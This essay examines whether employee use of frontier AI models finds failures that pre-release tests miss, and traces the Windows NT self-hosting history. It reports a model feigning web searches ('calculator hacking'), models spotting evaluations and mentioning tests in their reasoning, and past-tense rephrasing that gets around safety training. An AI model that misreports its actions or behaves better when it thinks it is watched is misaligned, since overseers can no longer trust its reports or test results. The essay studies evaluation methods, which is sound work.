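# Does staff use of frontier AI models find failures that testing before release misses? The evidence so far and the Windows NT precedent

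## What staff use is, and how to tell whether it finds what tests miss

Companies that build AI models usually let their own employees use a new model for work such as writing code, drafting memos and running experiments before customers get it. This is staff use, which the software industry calls dogfooding and has done with its own products since the 1980s. For the most advanced models, this internal stage lasts weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), and other teams run planned tests on the model during that time. The question is whether employees doing their ordinary work run into failures that those tests miss.

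It is hard to tell whether staff use finds failures that tests miss. Developers publish little about how they use their models internally, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes as a significant gap. Staff and testers also talk to each other, so a complaint from one group can become a test for the other within days, making it unclear who found the failure. Nobody has a list of the failures that both groups missed, so it is impossible to calculate what share of all failures either group found.

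### Staff use and planned tests

Staff use means that a developer's employees do their ordinary work with a product before its release. Raymond Chen (2011), in *Microspeak*, gives the example of Microsoft's Office team, which writes all its documents in a recent build of Office. The practice can disrupt work. Chen's other example is a mail server that runs unfinished software on an unfinished version of Windows. When a bug in one causes the other to fail, the Windows division has no email while someone looks for the cause. But Microsoft would rather encounter that bug itself than leave it for customers.

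The extreme form of staff use is self-hosting, in which the people writing an operating system build the next version on the current one. Microsoft's Windows NT team did this, which Coding Horror's *Showstopper!* calls perhaps the ultimate case of dogfooding. Self-hosting works best with a daily build, a complete version of the product that the team assembles every day from everyone's latest code. A mistake that one programmer submits on Monday is then on every colleague's machine by Tuesday.

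Pre-release evaluation covers all the planned testing of a model before release. Much of it consists of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes one, SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model real bug reports from popular Python projects and runs each project's tests on the repair. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A red-teamer might put a harmful request into the past tense, which can get around safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An A/B test comes later, around the time of release. A small share of real users get the new version, and the developer compares their reactions with everyone else's. A chatbot company might switch one user in a hundred to a new model and count how many come back the next day.

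It also matters which version of a model people are testing. The evaluation team may well be testing one snapshot, a version saved at one point in training, while the company's programmers use an earlier one. The same model can also behave differently under different test conditions, such as a different harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and memory. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is a harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can shift by about 5 to 20 percentage points with the format of the test.

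A harness makes agentic sessions possible. In these sessions, a model takes many steps with tools, often with little human attention. For example, it might spend an hour repairing a program while the programmer is in a meeting. Because people often aren't watching closely, developers use offline monitoring, the automated review of recorded sessions. A second model might review the day's transcripts overnight and flag any in which the first model deleted files without permission. Some developers add a soak period, a fixed time during which a change runs in limited use before it goes to everyone, such as a week on employees' machines. When the model is released, the developer publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's system cards, for instance, include results on a set of real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

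### Where the word comes from

The word "dogfooding" comes from Microsoft. In the 1980s Paul Maritz, an executive, was running LAN Manager, a networking product that had no customers and was losing badly to Novell's. GeekWire's *Eat your own dog food* gives the story as Maritz later told it on a podcast. Jim Harris, a colleague in sales, liked to end presentations by asking whether the dogs would eat the dog food. Maritz borrowed the phrase in an email telling his team that if they had no users, they would have to become the users and eat their own dog food. Brian Valentine, an engineering leader, then set up an internal server named "dogfood", and the expression spread through the company.

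Caplan-Bricker (2013), writing in *The New Republic*, dates the email to 1988, while GeekWire gives no year. Caplan-Bricker calls it the first recorded use of the phrase and quotes Maritz as writing that they would have to "eat our own dogfood and test the product ourselves". Maritz sent the email to one colleague, according to Caplan-Bricker, or to the team, according to GeekWire. Maritz himself has confirmed the email, but the evidence for the year is slightly weaker.

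In 2001, Fog Creek Software, a small company, thought it was about three weeks from shipping CityDesk, a program for building websites. The team had tested it by checking that every menu worked. Then a co-founder took a copy home and tried to build a simple site. Joel on Software's *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001) reports that within a minute he hit bugs that stopped him from continuing, and that he found 45 in no more than two hours. He admits that many of the 45 were inconveniences rather than defects, but importing a single newspaper article took him a full day because he had to fix about 65 links to 35 pictures by hand. Checking the menus would not have found this problem, since the menus worked.

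### Three ways to miss a failure

When a model passes its tests and then fails in use, it helps to know what went wrong with the testing.

Testing may miss a failure because nobody tested for it. In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was a new kind of failure, and OpenAI was not tracking it when the model came out. Even a good benchmark would not have revealed it, because no one had thought to test for it.

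Testers can also look for a failure without provoking it. Calculator hacking illustrates this as well. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew about the behaviour and could look for it. Williams and colleagues took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They put most of the error down to differences between the test environment and the real one.

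Models can also tell tests from real work. The same researchers showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it which ones were tests. It identified 98.9 to 100% of the runs from standard tests and wrongly flagged 5.38% of real conversations. The tests are therefore easy to recognise, but this doesn't show that the model behaved better in them. There is some reason to suspect it might, because in tests of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) the model mentioned a test in its own reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8% of runs, against 0.018% of real conversations.

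Some failures are so rare that neither testing nor staff use is likely to find them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing one. The same study drew on roughly 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding tool, and a sample of that size would have about a 1% chance. Employees produce more sessions than that in total, but there are far fewer employees than customers. So if staff find failures that tests miss, it is probably because real work puts the model in situations that test writers don't think of or can't reproduce, rather than because of volume.

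Finally, people may see the warning and release the product anyway, as OpenAI did with an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. Adding more staff users in such a case would not have changed much, because the search had already produced a warning and the mistake was the decision to release.

### What counts as evidence

A case shows that staff use found what tests missed only if evaluation came first and did not show the failure. The failure must then have appeared in employees' ordinary work, before the product went to outsiders.

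The evaluation must come before the staff report, because a developer that tests for a failure only after staff report it doesn't learn whether the test would have caught it unprompted. The evaluation should also have covered the same snapshot in much the same harness, so that testers and staff were searching essentially the same system. The failure has to come up in ordinary work, which excludes employees who were red-teaming at the time. It also has to be found before release, because after that staff can learn from customers' complaints where to look.

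CityDesk meets the standard, but only by the founder's own account, and he doesn't say how many bugs the menu tests had found. Calculator hacking does not meet it, because the evidence comes from ChatGPT users after release. Williams and colleagues excluded employee conversations from that data, so their study cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed the problem earlier. An overruled warning may well qualify, since staff can find a failure that the tests missed even if managers then ignore the warning.

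One good case is enough to show that staff use can find failures that testing misses, but we can learn very little from it about how often this happens or how many failures nobody finds.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Biologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many animals live in a forest. They catch some, mark them, let them go, and come back another day to catch some more. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, then the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. This method is called capture-recapture. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, write it as

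N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ is the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, m the number of animals in both, and N the estimated population.

Software engineers use the same formula for inspections, in which several people separately read a document and look for defects. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) derives it for two inspectors. If one finds any given defect with probability p₁ and the other with probability p₂, then out of N defects they should find about Np₁ and Np₂, with Np₁p₂ in common. Multiplying the two inspectors' totals and dividing by the number in common cancels the probabilities and leaves N.

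In an invented example, tests of a model find 40 faults and staff find 25, with 10 faults on both lists. Staff use therefore adds 15 faults that the tests missed. Staff also catch 10 of the tests' 40 faults, or a quarter. If they catch a quarter of all faults, their 25 are a quarter of the total, which is 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different faults, which would leave 45 that nobody has found.

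The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

| Faults on both lists | Estimated total | Different faults found | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Someone has to decide which reports describe the same fault, and this can be difficult. For example, an employee might complain that the model deleted a folder, while a test records that the model exceeded its instructions in one run out of 200. These could be one failure or two. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples face the same problem. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how errors in reading the genes create "ghost" animals that are never caught again, which makes the population estimate too high.

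The formula also requires the two searches to be independent, meaning that staff must be just as likely to find a fault that tests found as one that tests missed. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review that covers the use of the method for counting infections, states that the estimate is too low if a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, and too high if it is less likely.

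With AI models there are reasons to expect both. Some faults are conspicuous and everyone finds them. Suppose a model has 200 faults, 40 of them conspicuous. Tests catch 30 of the conspicuous faults and staff catch 20, with 15 in common. Of the other 160, tests catch 10 and staff catch 5, with none in common. The lists again contain 40 and 25 faults, but the overlap is now 15, so the formula gives a total of about 67 instead of 200. Good engineering practice makes this worse, because teams add known failures to their tests. Anthropic advises teams to turn the failures that users report into test cases, which improves the tests but means they are no longer independent of what users find.

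But a developer may fix the faults that tests find before staff get the model. Staff can't find those faults again, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens when red-teamers look for failures that employees never meet in their work, such as help with building a weapon. We can't tell which effect is larger in a particular case, and according to the French review, checking for dependence takes at least one more source. Customers' reports could be that source, but they arrive after release.

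The method's record in software also gives little reason to trust a two-list estimate. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates its introduction for inspections to 1992, but the early studies could not check their estimates against the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues did this in 1997, using documents with known defects that professionals at NASA had inspected. One was a 17-page specification for a cash machine, which contained 29 defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and it could seriously underestimate how many defects remained. Tests and staff use are equivalent to only two inspectors, so I would treat the 45 unseen faults in the example as a sign that many remain, not as a number to plan around.

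Even an exact count of faults would not show how much each one matters. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, point out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They suggest dividing the number of faults that exactly one report mentions by the total number of reports. If employees file 200 reports and 12 faults appear only once, the chance that the next report describes a new fault is at most about 6%. This limit holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 bugs and 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true chance in just 53% of runs.

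It also reflects who filed the reports, and employees are not typical customers. Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* observes that developers usually aren't the intended audience for what they build. They also don't always use the same product as customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to run code on company servers when a public chatbot cannot. Staff can therefore encounter failures that customers never will, and a low rate of surprises inside the company is weak evidence of a low rate outside it.

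## How the Windows NT team worked on its own daily builds, 1988 to 1993

Microsoft's Windows NT team is the usual example of staff use done well. Microsoft hoped NT, a new operating system, would eventually replace MS-DOS, which then ran 80 percent of the world's personal computers, according to The Seattle Times' *Microsoft's Next Move* (1993). NT's developers did their daily work on it for more than two years before its release in July 1993.

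Most of the evidence about the team's routine comes from its members. The journalist G. Pascal Zachary interviewed all the main participants for his book *Showstopper!*, according to its publisher. Mark Lucovsky, one of the first engineers on the project, described the routine in a 2000 conference talk, *Windows: A Software Engineering Odyssey*. He and David Thompson, who led the work on networking, also gave a long interview in 2003, which Thurrott's *SuperSite Flashback* (2013) reproduces.

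### Getting NT to run itself

The team formed in November 1988 under Dave Cutler, who had built operating systems at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and brought several of its engineers with him. The processor they were writing for, Intel's i860, was badly behind schedule, so at first they had no machine to run their system on and tested their code on a simulated i860 that ran under OS/2, an existing operating system. In December 1989 they gave up on the i860 and switched to a MIPS processor. The following spring they started in earnest on a version for Intel's 386, the standard PC chip. Lucovsky says they had put this off to avoid writing code that worked only on the 386.

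By March 1991 the NT team and a small group elsewhere in Microsoft were running NT, according to Thurrott's *Programming Windows*. The build lab, which assembled each new version, also moved onto NT that month. It is unclear exactly when NT first ran well enough for staff to work on it, but the first staff probably switched between September 1990, when simple command-line programs started to run on its new Windows interface, and March 1991.

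The version the team was switching to, called "Lite", had no graphics, only typed commands. During 1991 the team replaced it with a graphical version and then added networking. The first build that could use a network arrived in mid-August.

Networking made self-hosting riskier. NT now ran on the servers that held everyone's shared files as well as on individual PCs, so a server crash affected the whole team. One of Thompson's main jobs was to move the team's source code onto a server running NT while NT's method of storing files was still a prototype. He calls a failure of that server "a disaster". His group prepared carefully and made the move, and the team never went back.

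### A day's build

*How Microsoft Builds Software* (Cusumano and Selby, 1997) describes the first steps Microsoft's teams generally followed to change a product. A programmer who wanted to change how NT printed documents, for example, would copy the relevant files from the master version of the source code, change the copies, build a private version of the product and test it. A mistake at this stage would affect nobody else. When the change seemed to work, the programmer would check it in, which means adding it to the master version.

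In Lucovsky's account, programmers could check in code whenever it was ready, except during a morning quiet period of about four hours. The build lab copied the source code during that period and began turning it into a complete system, which took about five hours on a fast PC of the time. One or two pieces usually failed to compile, and the lab's staff fixed them by hand during the build.

The lab then checked that the new system would start and ran a few very basic tests. Programmers call this kind of check a smoke test because it is meant to show whether the product "smokes" when it runs (McConnell, 1996, *Daily Build and Smoke Test*). It only has to catch problems so serious that further testing would be a waste of time.

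In the early days, one person assembled the build in Lucovsky's office and emailed the team when it was ready. About 50 people installed and used it on their own machines, and Lucovsky then walked around the building and wrote down the problems they had run into. At 4pm the team also began stress testing, running the system under heavy load on about 100 machines to see what broke. Programmers fixed what they could and checked in the corrections, which everyone received in the next build.

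The published figures for this operation differ slightly. McConnell takes his from Zachary's book. *Beyond the Waterfall* (Cusumano and Smith, 1995), a study of Microsoft's methods published two years after NT's release, gives its own.

| | Lucovsky | McConnell | Cusumano and Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 6 million | 5.6 million | 4 to 5 million |
| Time for a full build | 5 hours | up to 19 hours | not given |
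| Developers | 200 | not given | about 200 |
| Testers | 140 | not given | about 200 |

The differences in size are small and may come from counting different things, since Cusumano and Smith count only the core product. The difference in build time matters more, because a five-hour build that starts in the morning is ready for stress testing at 4pm, but a 19-hour build is not ready until the next day, when the programmers have moved on to other work. McConnell's 19 hours is a maximum, and he says the team still managed to build every day. Four people worked full time on the builds.

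### One fault, from discovery to fix

When NT first ran on desktop PCs, the people who installed it couldn't use their email because Microsoft's internal mail program was written for DOS, and NT could not yet run DOS programs. This was a serious obstacle to self-hosting, because anyone who wanted to read a message had to use a second machine or go back to the old system, and would not find bugs in NT while doing so. Thompson rewrote the mail program, WizMail, to run directly on NT. He says he did it so that the team could "use only NT systems".

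This fault was easy to find, and one programmer could fix it. But the team already knew that DOS programs didn't work. Trying to use NT for their daily work showed them how much that mattered. The fix changed only the mail program, so every other DOS program still failed until the team finished the part of NT that ran them. By the standard in the previous section, this isn't a case of staff finding what tests missed, because no test had suggested that DOS programs worked.

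Thompson describes the more usual pattern in general terms. People who had to use the system saw its bugs and slowness, found whoever was responsible, and "asked" them to fix the problem. The quotation marks are in the interview and suggest that the requests were not always polite.

### How Cutler enforced the practice

Cutler made self-hosting mandatory. "We're going to run on the program we build," he insisted, according to Zachary, who describes the policy as part macho stunt and part common sense. Each programmer wrote only a small piece of NT but had to put up with the faults in all the others. Cutler expected this to make people fix bad code quickly and write better code in the first place.

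He also controlled what went into the build. To make the system more stable, he once ran the build lab himself for about a week. Anyone who wanted to check in code had to come to the lab and write the request on a whiteboard. Thompson also took a turn in the lab and accepted 85 changes in one day, the most the team had ever had.

Cutler followed the rules he set. He wrote critical parts of NT himself, and in the last months he was in the office from 6am until late at night almost every day, according to Stanford's *The NT Story*, which draws on Zachary. He could also be frightening. In 1992, when someone told him about a new fault in NT, he put his fist through a wall. His staff later framed a piece of the wall and gave it to him for his birthday, and The Seattle Times reports that he laughed.

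Some of them took his temper as a compliment. "He only yells at people he likes," said Kyle Shannon, one of the two engineers in charge of the build lab near the end. Looking back, Lucovsky thought that refusing to tolerate sloppiness was a great idea, but that the abuse and intimidation got out of control, and that a team can't keep calling people stupid and expect them to listen. Shouting can also undermine self-hosting, which depends on people reporting problems quickly, including ones they caused, because people who expect to be shouted at have a reason to keep quiet.

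### Deciding which bugs could delay the release

As the release approached, the team had to decide which of its known bugs to fix. The worst were showstoppers, which McConnell defines as bugs that prevent a program from starting or make it hazardous to use. Zachary named his book after the term.

Cusumano and Smith describe how Microsoft's teams ranked bugs. Whoever found a bug entered it in a database, explained how to reproduce it, and rated its severity from 1 to 4. Severity 1 meant the bug crashed the system, while severity 4 meant it was not critical and might just be a feature request. Before a release, managers usually argued over how to rank the remaining bugs. Near the end of a project, a committee met every day to review those bugs and choose which to fix. Its four members came from development, testing, program management and customer support.

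An employee whose machine crashed could therefore report a severity 1 bug, but the committee decided whether to fix it. This was reasonable because any repair late in a project can break something else. After the planned code was complete, senior managers had to approve any further change.

The NT team may not have followed this procedure exactly. Cusumano and Smith say that Microsoft's process came mainly from the group that made the Excel spreadsheet program, and that each team could change the details. Thompson remembers 15 to 20 people in a room passing around paper reports. The team certainly let the schedule slip. Lucovsky says they had planned to finish in 18 months and missed the date by three years. Cutler approved the release at 2.30pm on 26 July 1993, according to *Programming Windows*.

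### What testers and outside users added

According to Zachary, Cutler thought that having professional testers encouraged programmers to believe someone else would catch their mistakes, and he wanted programmers to test their own code. NT still had 140 testers, or seven for every ten developers, and several kinds of failure were unlikely to show up through self-hosting.

One was failure on other hardware. NT had to run on several kinds of processor, and a programmer using an Intel PC would never see a fault that occurred only on MIPS machines. The blog jmmv's review of Zachary's book says that the team kept a MIPS version working throughout and would not release NT until most of the tests passed on it.

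Customers' programs caused more trouble. NT had to run software written for earlier versions of Windows, and late in the project each fix for one program caused a new batch of failures in others. Months of self-hosting hadn't prepared the team for this, because programmers who spend the day writing and compiling code use only a small part of what customers use. A tool that recorded every request a program made to the operating system solved the problem. Developers could then see, without waiting for testers, where NT didn't behave as the program required.

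Security is perhaps the clearest example of a problem that self-hosting missed. In the second half of 1991, when the team had written about 80 percent of the code, Paul Maritz, who had written the dog food email, asked its leaders whether he could store a spreadsheet on NT that only Bill Gates could open. He couldn't. The team had been running NT for at least five months by then, but colleagues who share their code have little reason to lock files against each other, so their daily use didn't expose a gap that a bank would have noticed at once. Adding the security features that businesses needed took several more months.

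Microsoft also gave early versions to outsiders. By May 1993 thousands of businesses and software developers were testing NT, according to The Seattle Times, and Microsoft had sold 65,000 kits for writing NT programs. Outside tests, or beta tests, were useful mainly because customers had such varied equipment. Cusumano and Smith say that Microsoft used large beta tests to catch rare cases that don't occur on typical machines. Theimer writes in *Software Development at Microsoft* that even hundreds of thousands of outside users of Windows 2000, a later version of NT, could cover only a fraction of the possible combinations of hardware and software.

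Most of these outsiders never reported anything. Cusumano and Smith put the usual response rate at 5 to 6 percent. At that rate, about 3,250 to 3,900 buyers of the 65,000 kits would have sent in comments, still roughly ten times the number of developers and testers on the team. But an outsider's report was harder to act on, because Lucovsky couldn't walk down the corridor to look at a crashed machine in a New York bank, as he could with a colleague's.

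When NT came out, reviewers complained that it was too big and too slow. The staff probably knew this already, since Thompson says using the system made its slowness obvious. Lucovsky's list of the team's goals puts portability, reliability, extensibility and compatibility ahead of speed. This was a choice that more self-hosting would not have changed.

### How far to trust the accounts

These are recollections, and some details differ between accounts. Lucovsky's slides from 2000 list seven people at the start, while the conference's summary of the same talk, *From NT OS/2 to Windows 2000 and Beyond*, mentions 12 engineers, and in 2003 he said six. His slides give five hours for a full NT build, but in the interview he said that a Windows build had always taken 12 hours. These discrepancies don't cast doubt on the general routine, which Thompson also describes, but they are a reason not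 to rely on any single number.

Lucovsky's daily defect figures are also less precise than they look, because he seems to have calculated them from an estimate rather than counted actual defects. For NT's first release, he reports one defect a day in the shared code, and 20 minutes to fix it. He also estimates that even the best developers check in a serious mistake at least twice a year. With 200 developers, that makes 400 mistakes a year, or 1.1 a day. The same calculation gives his daily figures for every later version.

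The sources also overlap, since McConnell's figures for NT come from Zachary and Thurrott's history quotes Zachary too. Cusumano and Selby have the broadest evidence, with 38 interviews and thousands of pages of confidential documents, but they studied Microsoft as a whole.

Above all, there is no comparison group, because nobody built a second NT without self-hosting. The team also had very good programmers, 140 testers and more than four years, and many of its members worked weekends for over two of those years. Any of these could explain much of the result. McConnell strongly recommends daily builds, but he writes in O'Reilly's *The Bottom Line on the Daily Build and Smoke Test*, an extract from his book *Rapid Development*, that he knows of no quantitative data on whether they shorten schedules. Another extract, O'Reilly's *Side Effects of the Daily Build and Smoke Test*, bases its claim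 that daily builds improve overall quality on what developers told Zachary.

Neither Lucovsky nor Thompson says how many bugs staff found through self-hosting and how many testers found, so it is impossible to estimate how many both groups missed. Their accounts can show which conditions were present on the NT team, but not how much each contributed.

### The conditions that made it work

Lucovsky remembers that defects held up parts of the NT team's process but "didn't stop the whole machine", and that there was very little downtime. The exception was a server crash, which affected everyone. His account differs from Cusumano and Smith's description of Microsoft's practice, in which a failed build stopped everyone until the developer responsible had repaired it. It also conflicts with a common explanation for the success of self-hosting, which is that a bad build stopped everyone's work and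 so gave everyone a reason to fix it.

Programmers therefore depended on the build, though they did not always stop working when it broke. Mitchell Duncan, who ran the build lab with Shannon, often slept in his office during the last months, and programmers still came to him at night shouting that they needed another build. Their urgency suggests that they could not work as well on the previous week's version.

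Staff also have to use what customers will get, and the evidence that the NT team did is fairly good. The team had one main version of the source code, and its source control system couldn't maintain separate branches. Every programmer's changes went into the same product, which eventually became NT 3.1, the first release. But in early 1991 staff still had no graphics or networking, so they couldn't find faults in either. Their hardware was also unusual. The team's first PCs in 1988 were top-of-the-line machines that Lucovsky calls "ungodly expensive", although the price of such machines fell a good deal before 1993.

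Daily builds also made it easier to find the cause of a failure. If the product worked on day 17 and failed on day 18, McConnell explains, something that changed between the two builds broke it. On Thompson's busiest day, that would have left 85 changes to consider. But the team had divided the code into 10 to 12 well-separated projects, and a crash in printing would have pointed to only a few of them. The method works less well for a fault that takes a week to appear, because any of several builds could have introduced it. It also didn't help much with customers' programs, for which the team needed a new tool.

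Someone also needs the authority to put repairs first. Cutler clearly had it, and his week in the build lab shows that he was willing to slow everyone down to keep the system stable. Microsoft's general rule was that a developer who broke the build had to fix it immediately. Cusumano and Selby compare this to Toyota's factories, where workers can stop the production line when they see a defect. Late in the project, NT developers wore beepers so that the lab could call them in at 3am. Ordinary programmers on the NT team had some of this authority too. Lucovsky says that everyone owned all the code, and that anyone who found something broken had a right and a duty to fix it.

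As that rule suggests, self-hosting depended on bugs being found by people who could also repair them. A programmer whose machine crashed could look at the source code, work out what had happened and either fix the bug or walk to the office of someone who could. Very little information was lost between the complaint and the repair. An accountant whose spreadsheet crashes can describe what happened but usually can't say why. Self-hosting works unusually well for operating systems because their builders are also heavy users.

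Finally, the team was small enough to share one build. A programmer could keep the entire source code on a small hard drive and easily keep up with everyone else's changes. The team had about one defect a day, and each took 20 minutes to fix, so sharing a single version took up very little of its time. But Lucovsky says that shared ownership of the code works in groups of fewer than 150 people and "fails miserably" in large ones, and the team had 200 developers by the time NT 3.1 shipped.

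## Where self-hosting broke down as Windows grew, 1994 to 2018

The Windows team kept growing after it released NT 3.1. *How Many Lines of Code in Windows?* (2005), a short blog post, reproduces these figures from Vincent Maraia's book *The Build Master*:

| Release | Date | Developers | Testers | Lines of code (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT 3.1 | July 1993 | 200 | 140 | 4–5 |
| NT 3.5 | September 1994 | 300 | 230 | 7–8 |
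| NT 3.51 | May 1995 | 450 | 325 | 9–10 |
| NT 4.0 | July 1996 | 800 | 700 | 11–12 |
| Windows 2000 | December 1999 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 29+ |
| Windows XP | October 2001 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 40 |
| Windows Server 2003 | April 2003 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 50 |

Windows 2000 had seven times as many developers as NT 3.1 and about six times as much code. In total, more than 5,000 people worked on the project. According to the abstract of Lucovsky's talk, they were the largest group of engineers Microsoft had ever assembled for a single project.

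### One build for 5,000 people

Lucovsky says that by Windows 2000 the source code, which had once fitted on a small hard drive, needed about 50 gigabytes. Setting up a new machine took a week, and keeping it up to date with colleagues' changes took two hours a day. The original 10 to 12 projects had grown to 180, and they were no longer well separated because programmers often reached into other teams' code. This made it harder to tell which team had caused a crash.

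A full build took eight hours, up from five for NT 3.1, even though the lab had a much faster machine. Programmers now needed written permission to check in code, and the build lab approved about 100 changes a day by hand. When part of a build failed, the lab stopped everything until someone fixed it, so one mistyped build instruction could hold up more than 5,000 people.

The team's habits changed too. Microsoft had merged other teams into the NT group, and many of the newcomers had never worked under Cutler's rules. Lucovsky illustrates how shared ownership of the code weakened with the example of a developer who says he doesn't own the broken code and that people should "see Mark".

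### Why a large team breaks the build every day

Even very careful programmers will break a shared build constantly if there are enough of them. If N developers each break it r times a year, and there are D working days in a year, then

breaks per day = N × r / D

If 2,000 developers each break the build once a year, and there are 250 working days, the build breaks an average of 8 times a day. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a day without any is about e⁻⁸, or 1 in 3,000, so the team would get about one clean day every 12 years. A team of 200 equally careful developers would average 0.8 breaks a day and have a clean build on about 45% of days.

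Hiring better programmers would not solve this. For the team of 2,000 to have a clean build on half its working days, each developer could break it only about once every 11 or 12 years.

Lucovsky's own estimate for Windows 2000 is worse, because he assumes that people make more mistakes in a larger body of code and take longer to fix them. At four mistakes per developer per year and 40 minutes per repair, 1,400 developers would make 15.3 mistakes a day, which would take 10.2 hours to fix. Adding the eight-hour build gives more than 18 hours, if the lab has to fix the mistakes one at a time. He spreads the mistakes over 365 days, but over 250 working days there would be about 22 a day. Either rate supports his conclusion that even the best large teams are "always broken" if they all share one version.

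This weakens the incentive that self-hosting gave the NT team, because when 5,000 people are waiting for a build, almost none of them can help repair it.

### Separate branches and their price

Microsoft's solution was to give teams their own branches, which are separate lines of the source code where a team can make changes without affecting anyone else. The Windows group chose a new source control system in March 1999 and moved to it while still working on Windows 2000. It then set up seven build labs, each serving different teams. Every lab automatically produced a complete, installable version of Windows at 10am and 10pm, and if the build failed, only that lab's teams had to wait. Setting up a machine now took three hours instead of a week, and the daily update took five minutes.

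Under Lucovsky's plan, one team at a time merged its changes into the main version, so that if that version broke, everyone would know which team had caused it.

But some faults appear only when two teams' changes are combined. For example, the multimedia team might change how Windows plays sound while the networking team changes how it handles internet calls. Each change could work perfectly on its own team's machines, yet the two could fail together. Before the changes were combined, the people running each version could not find the fault, however heavily they used Windows.

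How long a change takes to reach other teams depends on how often branches are merged. Raymond Chen gives a simplified example in which small teams pass their changes to a larger branch twice a week, and each larger branch passes them to the main version once a week. A change that a programmer finishes on a Tuesday might reach the larger branch on Wednesday and the main version the following Tuesday. Other teams then have to copy it from there.

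The real delays could be much longer. Moishe Lettvin, a developer on Windows Vista, worked in a branch four levels below the main version. Microsoft's *When your feature hits the blogosphere* quotes him as saying that his code took one to three months to reach the main version and some multiple of that to reach other teams. His feature depended on two other teams, and the main version was the only branch all three shared. A colleague on one of those teams could install a new build every morning and still be using code that Lettvin had replaced months earlier.

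The Microsoft engineer who quotes Lettvin had worked on branching himself and defends the practice. He accepts that the timetable may have been too unpredictable, but he thinks large teams need separate branches and that protecting the main version matters even more. Having 2,000 people check in to one version would break it all day, which supports his case for branches but doesn't show that every branch was worth the delay.

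In *Assessing the Value of Branches with What-if Analysis* (2012), Bird and Zimmermann estimated how much sooner changes to Windows would have reached other people without particular branches, and how many more conflicts would have resulted. Removing the branches that caused long delays and prevented few conflicts would have saved 8.9 days per change and added an average of only 0.04 conflicts. They counted a conflict when two branches changed the same file, which doesn't measure faults that users would notice, so removing the branches might have done more harm than this figure suggests. Still, almost nine days is a long time to wait for colleagues to start using a change.

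Branches therefore kept self-hosting going by having many staff run their own team's version of Windows instead of the combined product, which everyone had run on NT. Some of Anthropic's staff later did the same with Claude Code. Microsoft came to regard this as a strength. Its *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) describes an "aggressive" self-hosting culture, and explains that this means making sure local teams run their own builds and pursue any problems they find.

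### Longhorn's unstable builds

Longhorn was Microsoft's name for the Windows XP successor that it eventually released as Windows Vista. In October 2003, after more than two years of work, the preview Microsoft prepared for outside developers was still a very early and incomplete build, according to *Programming Windows*. The enthusiasts' site longhorn.ms reports that in January 2004 Jim Allchin, the executive in charge of Windows, wrote in a memo that Longhorn was "a pig" and that he saw no solution.

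The best contemporary account is Guth (2005), *Battling Google, Microsoft Changes How It Builds Software*, which is based on interviews with Allchin, Bill Gates and several engineers. Ideally the team would have combined everyone's code each night and fixed the bugs the next day, but with 4,000 engineers this was nearly impossible. People often had to search thousands of lines of code by hand to find the cause of a bug, whereas the NT team could usually start with the previous day's changes.

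Terry Crowley worked on Office at the time, in close contact with the Windows team. He writes in a HackerNoon essay that Windows became less stable as teams added features, and that for long periods they could barely assemble a release, let alone have staff use it widely. He describes this as the usual pattern for Windows projects, which Longhorn took to an extreme. Self-hosting failed during those periods because there was no combined product that staff could use for their work.

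It's less clear how much of this was due to branches. BetaWiki's *Windows build FAQ* claims that the system of numbered labs left components poorly integrated, which made builds unstable and contributed to Longhorn's failure. A page on longhorn.ms says that a lab typically stopped accepting new code a few weeks before a planned merge to fix bugs, so other teams received code that was already weeks old. Both are hobbyists' sites, and neither proves that branches were the main cause, but the delays they describe match Lettvin's account.

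### The 2004 reset

In July 2004 Allchin told Gates that Longhorn was not going to work. At first Gates wanted to give the team more time. On 26 August, Allchin announced to hundreds of Windows engineers that they would start again from the cleaner code of Microsoft's server version of Windows. The next day Microsoft postponed WinFS, a new system for storing and searching files, which Gates had particularly wanted.

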